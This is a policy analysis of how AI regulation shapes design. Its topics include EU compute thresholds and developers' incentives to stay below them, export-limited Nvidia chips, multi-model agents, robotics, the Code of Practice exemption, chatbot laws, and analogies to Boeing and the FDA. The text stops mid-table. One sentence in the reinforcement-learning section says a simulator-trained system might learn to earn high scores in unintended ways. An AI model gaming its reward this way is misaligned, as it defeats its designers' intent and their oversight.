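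Some well-known models fell a little below the limit of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 6.3 × 10^24. But Meta also trained a 405-billion-parameter version with 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the limit. It was offering customers a range of sizes, and the 70-billion-parameter model happened to fall below the limit.

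The data are even less informative about 10^26 FLOP. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, was clearly above that level. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but called the figure speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Both models came out before California adopted its law. A US executive order had earlier used 10^26 as a reporting threshold, but the government has since revoked the order.

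Most of the estimates are also too rough to show which side of a limit a model is on. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little about a language model's training, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. In its own checks, these inferences were off by an average factor of 2.2, and the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placed the model above the EU limit. For Inflection-2.5, the developer's statements implied 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much compute.

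### How to test for clustering

A researcher could look for clustering below 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's full database of more than 3,700 models, which includes many below that limit, unlike Epoch's list of models above it. The researcher could group the models into bins by training compute, using a logarithmic scale so that each bin covers the same ratio, then fit a smooth curve to the bins away from the limit and extend it across the bins near the limit. The extended curve estimates how many models each bin near the limit would contain if the limit had no effect.

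Let n be the observed number of models in a bin and n̂ the number the curve predicts. Two sums then measure avoidance:

Excess below the limit = Σ (n − n̂), over the bins just below it

Shortfall above the limit = Σ (n̂ − n), over the bins just above it

If developers have shrunk models to escape the law, there should be more models than expected below the limit and about as many missing above it, because each shrunk model moves from one group to the other. An excess below the limit without a shortfall above it would suggest another cause. Economists have used this method on tax returns and on the weights of Japanese cars under fuel-economy rules.

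The researcher should repeat the test at a level with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and on models released before December 2023. Similar clusters in those tests would suggest a cause other than the law. Rounding could create a cluster at 10^25, since developers who publish their compute tend to give round numbers. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.

With so few models, the test could miss a good deal of avoidance. Suppose the curve predicts six models just below the limit. If three developers shrink their models to get under it, the researcher would expect to see nine, but random variation alone would produce nine or more about 15% of the time. The count would have to reach 11 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Errors in the compute estimates make avoidance even harder to detect. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be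 estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which would spread a real cluster across both sides of the limit.

More models will make this question easier to answer. The table shows two forecasts of how many models will exceed each limit, one from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and one from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Epoch AI's ranges run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one, while the other paper's ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

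| Forecast | Limit | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own training run, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. The number of models with legal duties could be higher than Epoch AI's count. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for the EU limit, at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

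Comparing these forecasts with the number of models that eventually appear wouldn't show whether developers avoided a limit. The forecasts are a rough baseline for development without the laws, since they extrapolate from trends that mostly predate them, but their ranges are too wide. If ten developers avoided the EU limit and the total came to 155 instead of 165, nobody could tell that avoidance had lowered it.

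### Cheaper models as a rival explanation

Even a clear move towards smaller models might have nothing to do with the law. Developers have long had a commercial reason to build small, sparse models and train them for a long time. Halving the active parameters roughly halves the computation needed for each answer, so a developer with many users can spend more on training a small model and recover the money later.

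Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, with about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That works out at about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is more than 90 times the ratio of 20 that is efficient for training alone. Low running costs can explain this choice, but the EU's systemic-risk limit can't, because the model used only about a fourteenth of the compute needed to reach it.

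The two explanations predict different patterns of model size near a limit. The most economical size depends on chip prices, demand and the state of the technology, so it should vary between companies and change over time. None of those factors gives a developer a reason to stop at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If models stayed clustered just under 10^25 FLOP while chips became cheaper, that would suggest developers were responding to the law, especially if the cluster moved up when the Commission raised the limit.

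Changes that affect only the legal count would be even stronger evidence that a developer was designing around the limit. For example, a developer might start publishing its synthetic training data as its compute total approached 10^25, so that the Commission's exemption for public data would apply. Publishing the data would not make the model cheaper to run, and it would give competitors free training material.

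Company documents, such as early plans for a training run, could settle whether a developer changed a particular model to stay under a limit. A plan for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that was cut to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP after legal advice would be much better evidence than any cluster of models just below the limit. The AI Office can ask for these documents, though the public might never see them.

So far, leading developers have kept increasing their training compute. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of cutting compute. This rules out a general shift to designs that stay under the limits, but a few smaller developers could still have restricted their compute for that reason.

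### Chips built to fit export limits

Nvidia has openly designed products to fit a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, began requiring a licence to sell a chip to China if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992.

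Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but slower links between chips. It later slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800.

| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Processing score | Relation to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Designed before the limits; over both in 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Designed to stay under the 2022 link limit |
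| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Over both 2022 limits |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Designed to stay under the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Designed to stay under a 2023 processing limit of 2,400 |

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added limits based on a chip's processing score relative to its area. A chip like the H20 now had to keep its processing score below 2,400, and the H20's score was within 1.4% of that limit. The H20's links were as fast as the H100's, and it could read its memory faster, which is useful for running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too.

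The rule clearly changed the design of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia made versions such as the H800 for the Chinese market, lowering the specification that regulators measured, and kept selling the unrestricted chips elsewhere. It is much more doubtful that the change served the rule's purpose, which was to slow China's development of advanced AI. The H800 kept the H100's full peak processing speed, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

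The slower links then affected how DeepSeek trained its model. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao and colleagues at the company explain that Nvidia had cut the H800's link speed to comply with regulation, and they describe several design choices that fit the hardware:

- DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. In this technique, several chips share each calculation and constantly exchange partial results, which works badly over slow links.
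- Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, so they spend less time waiting.
- The model has 256 specialised experts in each sparse layer, spread over eight machines during training. For each token, the routing component may choose experts on at most four of them.

The export limit best explains the first choice, because the links Nvidia slowed were the ones between chips in the same machine. The routing rule reduces traffic between machines, which travels over a separate, slower network. With H100s, that network would have been just as slow and the links inside each machine would have been faster, so DeepSeek would have had at least as much reason to limit routing. DualPipe would also have been useful on unrestricted chips. The limit doesn't explain why DeepSeek chose a sparse model either, since sending tokens to experts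 on different chips adds traffic.

### French firms that stay below 50 employees

A threshold in French labour law works more like those in AI safety laws, because a firm that crosses it takes on extra duties but can keep operating. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other obligations. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used administrative records on French firms, matched to their patents, to study how the threshold affected innovation.

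A successful invention usually makes a firm grow. A firm with 49 employees takes on the extra duties if it grows, so an invention is worth less to it than to a firm with 30. The economists found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold.

Firms near the threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at changes in foreign demand, which a single French firm could hardly influence. They measured this demand by tracking how much foreign countries imported of the products each firm already exported. When demand rose, firms generally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less.

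The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns and estimated that the regulations had the same effect as a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. Most of the loss came from each firm innovating less. The loss was confined to incremental inventions and didn't extend to the most heavily cited patents. Firms seem to have given up small improvements, but not major ones, to avoid the duties. The study didn't measure whether workers were better protected, so it can't show whether the rules did more good than harm.

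A similar study of AI could check whether developers whose largest model is just below a limit expand their training less than others do after raising money or obtaining more chips. This might reveal avoidance that counting models would not.

### What it costs to cross a limit

Nvidia faced a much stronger incentive than AI developers do. A chip over the limit needed a licence that the US government was likely to refuse, so the company stood to lose a large market. The developer of a model over a compute threshold has to complete assessments and reports but can still sell the model. The chip case shows how precisely engineers can design to a number when crossing it is very expensive, but it is weak evidence of how they respond to paperwork. AI developers could face an incentive closer to Nvidia's if regulators use their strongest powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models,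 block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The duties in the French case are more similar, but their cost relative to the size of the business may be very different. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. If complying with a safety law cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 0.2% of this spending, and OpenAI would have little reason to weaken its main model to save the money.

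For a company near the EU limit, the same $10 million would matter much more. When Denain and Wu estimated two Chinese developers' training costs, they assumed that a chip as fast as the H800 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour and runs at 15% to 35% of its peak speed in pretraining. On those assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. At $2 an hour and 25% of peak speed, it costs about $22 million, so compliance would raise the cost by nearly half. If the planned run were just over the limit, shrinking it to avoid the compliance cost might make the model only slightly worse.

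Avoidance is therefore most likely among smaller developers training models near 10^25 FLOP, not at the frontier. Even they would find it hard to stay under the limit for long. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years, but a developer that stays just under a fixed compute limit will soon be training with a small fraction of what its competitors use if their training compute grows four- or fivefold a year.

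## Which ways of building AI fit badly with the law's picture of a model?

A company can total a model's training compute only if it knows where the model begins and ends. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the most detailed legal answer, which fits a language model that one company pretrains, fine-tunes and releases. Engineers are also building models that keep learning, teams of models, systems that learn mostly by trial and error, and robots. The Commission's answer fits these designs less well, which can make them cheaper or more expensive to bring to market.

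### Where a model begins and ends

Under the lifecycle rule, a provider's model remains the same model from the start of "the large pre-training run" onwards, even after release. The provider therefore writes one set of documentation and keeps it up to date. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must also assess and reduce its risks throughout the lifecycle.

The lifecycle rule can also affect deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. On a literal reading, a company keeps the 2027 deadline for anything it builds on a base model it released before the 2025 cutoff. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had not widely released a model from a new full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o in May 2024. If so,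 several of its models with new names may legally have been versions of an old one. OpenAI had good technical and commercial reasons to keep improving an existing base, so the deadline probably had little influence on that choice.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company must meet all the duties for that class.

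The limit is relative because adding the same data to a larger model takes more compute. A relative limit also gives a company with a fixed amount of compute a reason to start from a larger model. If the company uses 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it has used half the original compute and becomes a provider, but if the original took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it has used only a quarter and does not become one.

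Some developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure for a systemic-risk model, the Commission sets the modifier's limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the ordinary limit would be a third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^25, so the developer's secrecy cuts the modifier's limit to a fifth of what it would have been.

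All these duties depend on whether the model is general-purpose. A model meets the Commission's working test if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language or, from text prompts, images or video. The test gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The paragraph also counts a model that fails the test as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The table shows some of the Commission's examples.

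| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the working test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Trained on text, but not widely competent | 10^22 | No | No |
| Only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Only generates music with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Only plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Only models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

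The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the working test but is still general-purpose, so developers have little guidance on that exception. The exception matters because the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP does not apply to models that aren't general-purpose, however much compute their developers use.

### A model that keeps learning after release

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while people use it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a commercial system close to this in September 2025. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor recorded which suggestions programmers accepted, used reinforcement learning to make similar suggestions more likely, and released new weights several times a day. Tab does one narrow job, so it may not be general-purpose, but a developer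 could train a broader model this way.

If the original provider updates a model, every version is legally the same model. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to keep its documentation current, so the rule does little to discourage frequent updates.

Providers of systemic-risk models have additional safety duties, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how signatories can meet them. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change would materially undermine that explanation, the signatory must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas Cursor needed about two hours to release a new version and collect the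 data for the next one.

A provider that updates a systemic-risk model several times a day must therefore be able to argue that no update makes a material difference. The Code doesn't define "material" with a number, and many small changes could add up to a large one. The Code also calls for lighter, often automated tests at points the provider chooses, such as after a set amount of time or compute. A careful provider could run these tests on every update and begin a full assessment when the results moved past a set limit, but releasing a new version every few months would still be simpler.

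The provider could also leave the weights unchanged and have the system store what it learns as written notes, which the model reads before each task. This uses no training compute, though the Code may still require a new assessment if the notes materially change what the model can do. Any pressure towards notes probably makes these systems safer, because people can read and delete a note, while a lesson stored in the weights is hard to find or remove.

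It is unclear whether learning after release counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as work done to improve a model "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells providers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle. Suppose a provider releases a model after 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model then uses another 1% of that amount each week to keep learning. It would pass the threshold in its twelfth week if the later compute counts, and never pass it otherwise.

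The one-third rule has a similar problem when a customer keeps training someone else's model. A customer that uses 0.1% of the original compute each day becomes a provider after about 11 months if the updates count as one modification, but never does if each day's update counts separately. The Commission also has to decide who is modifying the model when a customer fine-tunes it on the provider's servers, and it suggests looking at who controls the weights.

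The rules are stricter when the whole system has a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. In its answers to companies, the European Commission explains that a system's evolution normally has no legal consequences, but that a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, which helps providers that can predict what their systems will learn. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

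Operators of older systems have a reason not to change them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system already in service when the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 will come under them only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep an old recruitment tool outside the rules by leaving it as it is, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

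### An agent made of several models

An agent can use one model to plan a task and others to carry it out, and the models may come from different companies. In July 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI combined models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to work on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. With up to 250 attempts per puzzle, the combined models solved more than 30% of the puzzles, compared with 23% for the OpenAI model alone.

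EU law has no separate category for agents. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent as an AI system that contains one or more models, so its developer and the models' providers can have different duties. The European Commission takes a similar view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary". In April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

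Some of the agent developer's duties are clear. An agent that deals with people must disclose that it is AI, and Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's new transparency guidelines also require it to disclose whom it is acting for. An agent with a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk rules. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. Many developers will find it easiest to write those exclusions into the instructions, which requires no change to the agent's architecture.

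The model rules leave more uncertainty, because no provision adds up the training compute of separate models in an agent. Five models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each use 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, yet each stays below the threshold. If a developer merged their weights into one model, the compute behind all five would count. The rule therefore gives a developer near the threshold a reason to keep models separate and have them exchange messages. The Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it classifies a model below the threshold, but the classification would apply only to that model, not to the whole agent.

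The rules may not require anyone to test the team as a whole. A provider that follows the Code must test a systemic-risk model with the tools and software it expects customers to use. For that duty to cover Sakana AI's system, three competing companies would have had to foresee that someone would combine their models. Such a combination can fail even if every part works. In a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren gives the example of trading algorithms that briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value although no individual system had malfunctioned.

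Developers still have a strong reason to build such teams, because they can perform better than a single model. Messages between models may also be easier to inspect than calculations inside one large model. But the combined agent still needs to be tested. Nannini and colleagues recommend that its developer start by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it affects, because these matter more to the developer's legal duties than the agent's architecture does.

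### A system trained mainly by reinforcement learning

The Commission describes a model that gets its general abilities from pretraining and is then refined. Some developers now rely much more on the later stage. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4. David Silver, who led work on the self-taught chess and Go program AlphaZero, has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text.

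When a company applies reinforcement learning to its own pretrained model, the result is legally the same model, however much its abilities change. The provider's existing duties continue, and the provider of a systemic-risk model must reassess it if the change is material.

The one-third rule works badly when an outside company applies reinforcement learning to an existing model. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3. This took about 101,000 hours of chip time, roughly 4% of the 2.66 million hours used for pretraining, and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 16% to more than 70%. The base model's weights were public, so another company could have done the same training and stayed far below the one-third limit.

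Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have also seen institutions quickly change a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of its original compute. The one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change was significant. But it has told companies that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, so few are likely to volunteer as providers. The rule encourages developers to build capable models this way and does not ensure that anyone will assess the new abilities.

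The rules apply less clearly to a system that has no pretraining stage. The Act's definition mentions large-scale self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, but does not require it. A system trained entirely by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, could therefore qualify as general-purpose if it became competent at many tasks. Its main training run would presumably count as "the large pre-training run". If the system never stopped learning, that run would never end, and the provider would have to choose when to document and assess the system.

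The compute count is also uncertain, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts at each task, before any weights change. These attempts count towards the 10^25 threshold, but a developer could argue that the narrower count used for the 10^23 and one-third tests excludes them.

A system that learns in a simulator has a small legal advantage because its developer has less to report about copyrighted training data. Developers are unlikely to give up human text for that advantage, since text is a very cheap source of knowledge. Learning in a simulator could make a system safer or less safe. Its training would not include instructions for making weapons, but the system might learn to earn a high score in ways its designers never intended.

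### A robot or world model

A robot's control model turns camera images and instructions into movements. A world model predicts how a scene will change, so a robot can use it to compare possible actions before it moves. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video, and Meta then trained a version for robots with 62 hours of robot recordings. V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and by itself produces neither text nor pictures, so it does not clearly produce a type of output on the Commission's list. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a world model from August 2025, clearly does, because it responds to a text prompt by generating video of a scene that the user can explore.

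Suppose a developer trained a successor to V-JEPA 2 with 10^26 FLOP and used it to control robots in thousands of factories. It would fail the working test, so regulators would not presume that it posed systemic risk. The Commission could still find it general-purpose under paragraph 20. That decision might depend on whether folding clothes, cooking and assembling engines are "distinct tasks" or parts of one task, moving objects. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of systemic risk, but their safety chapter applies only to models already classified as posing systemic risk.

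Providers have to make this judgement themselves. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and pose systemic risk. A robotics company that decides its model falls outside the law would have no duty to report that decision.

The finished robot must meet other rules whatever kind of model it uses. According to Mayer Brown, the 2026 amendments moved the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. These requirements will cover AI that serves as a safety component, so they may not lead anyone to examine the underlying model's general abilities.

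Some robot developers could avoid the definition fairly easily. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, introduced in April 2025, generates a short written instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then turns it into movements. If a similar model were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, its developer could take it outside the working test by removing the written step. Engineers would then lose a record that they could use to find out why a robot had made a mistake.

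No developer is known to have removed language for this reason. A 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed world models that predict abstract summaries, before EU negotiators had agreed on rules for general-purpose models. His Paris company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop the idea. The output test may favour his approach, but he chose it for scientific reasons.

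### Lighter duties for models similar to assessed ones

The Code of Practice reduces a signatory's duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with systemic-risk models, but those companies include most of the leading developers.

A reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know enough about its architecture, abilities and safeguards, and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

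- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The company knows of no difference, including in architecture, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A signatory with such a model doesn't have to have outside evaluators test it before release or give independent researchers free access to it afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report or update the report every six months. It must still run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

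These conditions favour models derived from existing ones, though not the most capable of them. A company automatically meets the knowledge requirement for any model it developed itself. If it makes a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model, it can easily compare the two and show that the new one is no more capable. A new flagship model will normally score higher than the assessed model and so won't qualify for the exemption, even if it has the same architecture.

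A new architecture can qualify for the exemption, but its developer has more to explain. Existing benchmarks may not measure what it does well, and the Code requires a wider safety margin when the comparison is uncertain. Signatories must also tell the AI Office about new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability. Much of this extra work is reasonable, since engineers know less about how an unfamiliar design might fail. But a new architecture that was easier to understand or control would face the same burden at first, so the exemption could slow the adoption of a safer design.

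Reference models from before July 2025 are a weak point because they may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. Small changes could also accumulate, because the Code does not clearly prevent an exempted model from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scored 2% higher than the last and the company judged every increase harmless, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original.

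### An airliner approved as a change to an old design

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can go wrong when a regulator assesses a new product as a version of an old one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967, and it certified the MAX in 2017 by amending the old certificate. Under the rules for changed aircraft, Boeing had to meet current standards for the parts it changed significantly, but could keep some older features. So the MAX kept a cockpit alerting system that would not have met the standard for a new design.

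The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Each time it acted, it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

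Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly it without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees had worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They presented it as an addition to an existing system.

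Boeing also changed MCAS during development, raising the limit on how far it could move the tail's stabiliser at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Some of the FAA officials who decided on the certification and training did not learn of the increase. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that regulators had focused too much on individual changes and not enough on their effect on the whole aircraft.

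The rule was a cause of some of the MAX's features, because the prospect of avoiding new training and new standards influenced what Boeing kept and how it described MCAS. Boeing also had other reasons to update the 737. Airbus was selling a more efficient version of its A320, and a completely new aircraft would have taken years longer. Certifying the MAX as a new type might not have prevented the crashes. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that doing so would not necessarily have made the aircraft safer.

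The Code of Practice protects better against one of these mistakes, because signatories must reassess a model before releasing a material change. But it also relies on the company to recognise which differences matter. A developer that wants the exemption has a reason to describe a new training method as a minor adjustment, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### Medical devices with change plans approved in advance

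The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the company makes them. Normally a company needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discouraged companies from improving AI software with new data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for such changes, called a *predetermined change control plan*, along with the device.

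Under the FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, a company should describe the changes it intends to make and explain how it will collect data, retrain the software and test each new version. It should also assess the benefits and risks. Suppose a program finds lung tumours on scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining for a third brand as long as the new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set and does no worse on the first two brands. The company can release a new version without asking the FDA again only if that version passes.

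An early example of a device with an approved change plan was Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart and which the FDA authorised in 2020. By mid-2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, but only a small minority had such a plan. Many companies may not need one, because they release fixed versions and can make minor changes without a new authorisation.

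The plans remove one reason to keep a device's software frozen, so they could change how companies design it. There is little evidence yet on whether patients do better as a result. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. These requirements suit occasional retraining much better than software that keeps learning by itself in hospitals.

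US law also limits the kind of gradual drift that the Code of Practice might permit. Companies often get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version that existed before those changes. A company therefore can't use a series of planned changes to move the standard for the next device.

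Article 43 of the AI Act already gives providers of high-risk systems something similar, but general-purpose models have no equivalent. A signatory to the Code describes how it expects to develop its model over the next six months and which conditions would undermine its safety case. The AI Office could turn these into a change plan by approving limits in advance, but deciding what to test would be difficult. Doctors can measure how well a program does a single task, such as looking for lung tumours, whereas a general-purpose model could pass every planned test after an update and still have gained a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test.

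## How have rules about chatbots changed the products?

Because chatbot laws apply to the finished product, a company can often comply by changing a feature without retraining the model. These laws should therefore affect design sooner than compute thresholds do. In the largest change so far, the companion app Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025, although no law required it to.

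### What counts as a companion chatbot

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, whether or not the company designed it as a companion. The definition covers a system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that the law probably covers most general-purpose language models, because users can prompt them to act like a friend.

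New York's first companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), is narrower. It covers a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship, but only if the system remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Its three tests are nearly the same as Oregon's, so a company could escape this law too by removing the unprompted questions.

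New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), largely stops companies from avoiding regulation this way when users are minors. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses through a natural-language interface, in writing or sound. It bars companies from offering minors twelve kinds of feature, including unprompted emotional questions, so removing those questions now helps a company comply with the law rather than avoid it. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also have broad definitions, which Tobey and colleagues summarize as any bot that simulates human conversation by text, audio or video.

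China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services in any format that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

The EU's duty is much simpler and applies whether or not the system is a companion. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design any system that deals directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is already obvious.

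The exclusions differ as much as the definitions do.

| Law | Customer-service bots | Video-game characters | Voice devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Excluded if used only for that or other business purposes | Excluded if they discuss only the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual content | Stand-alone assistants excluded unless they sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses |
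| New York, 2025 law | Excluded if used solely for that | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| New York, 2026 law | Excluded if they can't respond on other topics | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Oregon | Excluded if they operate solely for that | Excluded on terms similar to California's | Stand-alone assistants excluded, with no condition about relationships |
| Washington | Excluded unless they sustain a relationship and tend to provoke emotional responses | Excluded on terms similar to California's | Excluded on terms similar to California's |
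| China | Excluded if there is no ongoing emotional interaction | No specific exclusion | No specific exclusion |
| EU disclosure duty | No exclusion | No exclusion | No exclusion |

California's exclusions for smart speakers and video games were late amendments. They were among the changes that led some supporters to withdraw their backing for the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Oregon's exclusion for voice devices leaves the largest gap. A company could put a companion chatbot for lonely people in a smart speaker and argue that the law does not apply, no matter how attached users become to it.

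### What the laws require

The table lists the main features that these laws require or restrict. "California 2027" refers to Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026. Its enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Feature | Examples | What it assumes about the product |
|---|---|---|
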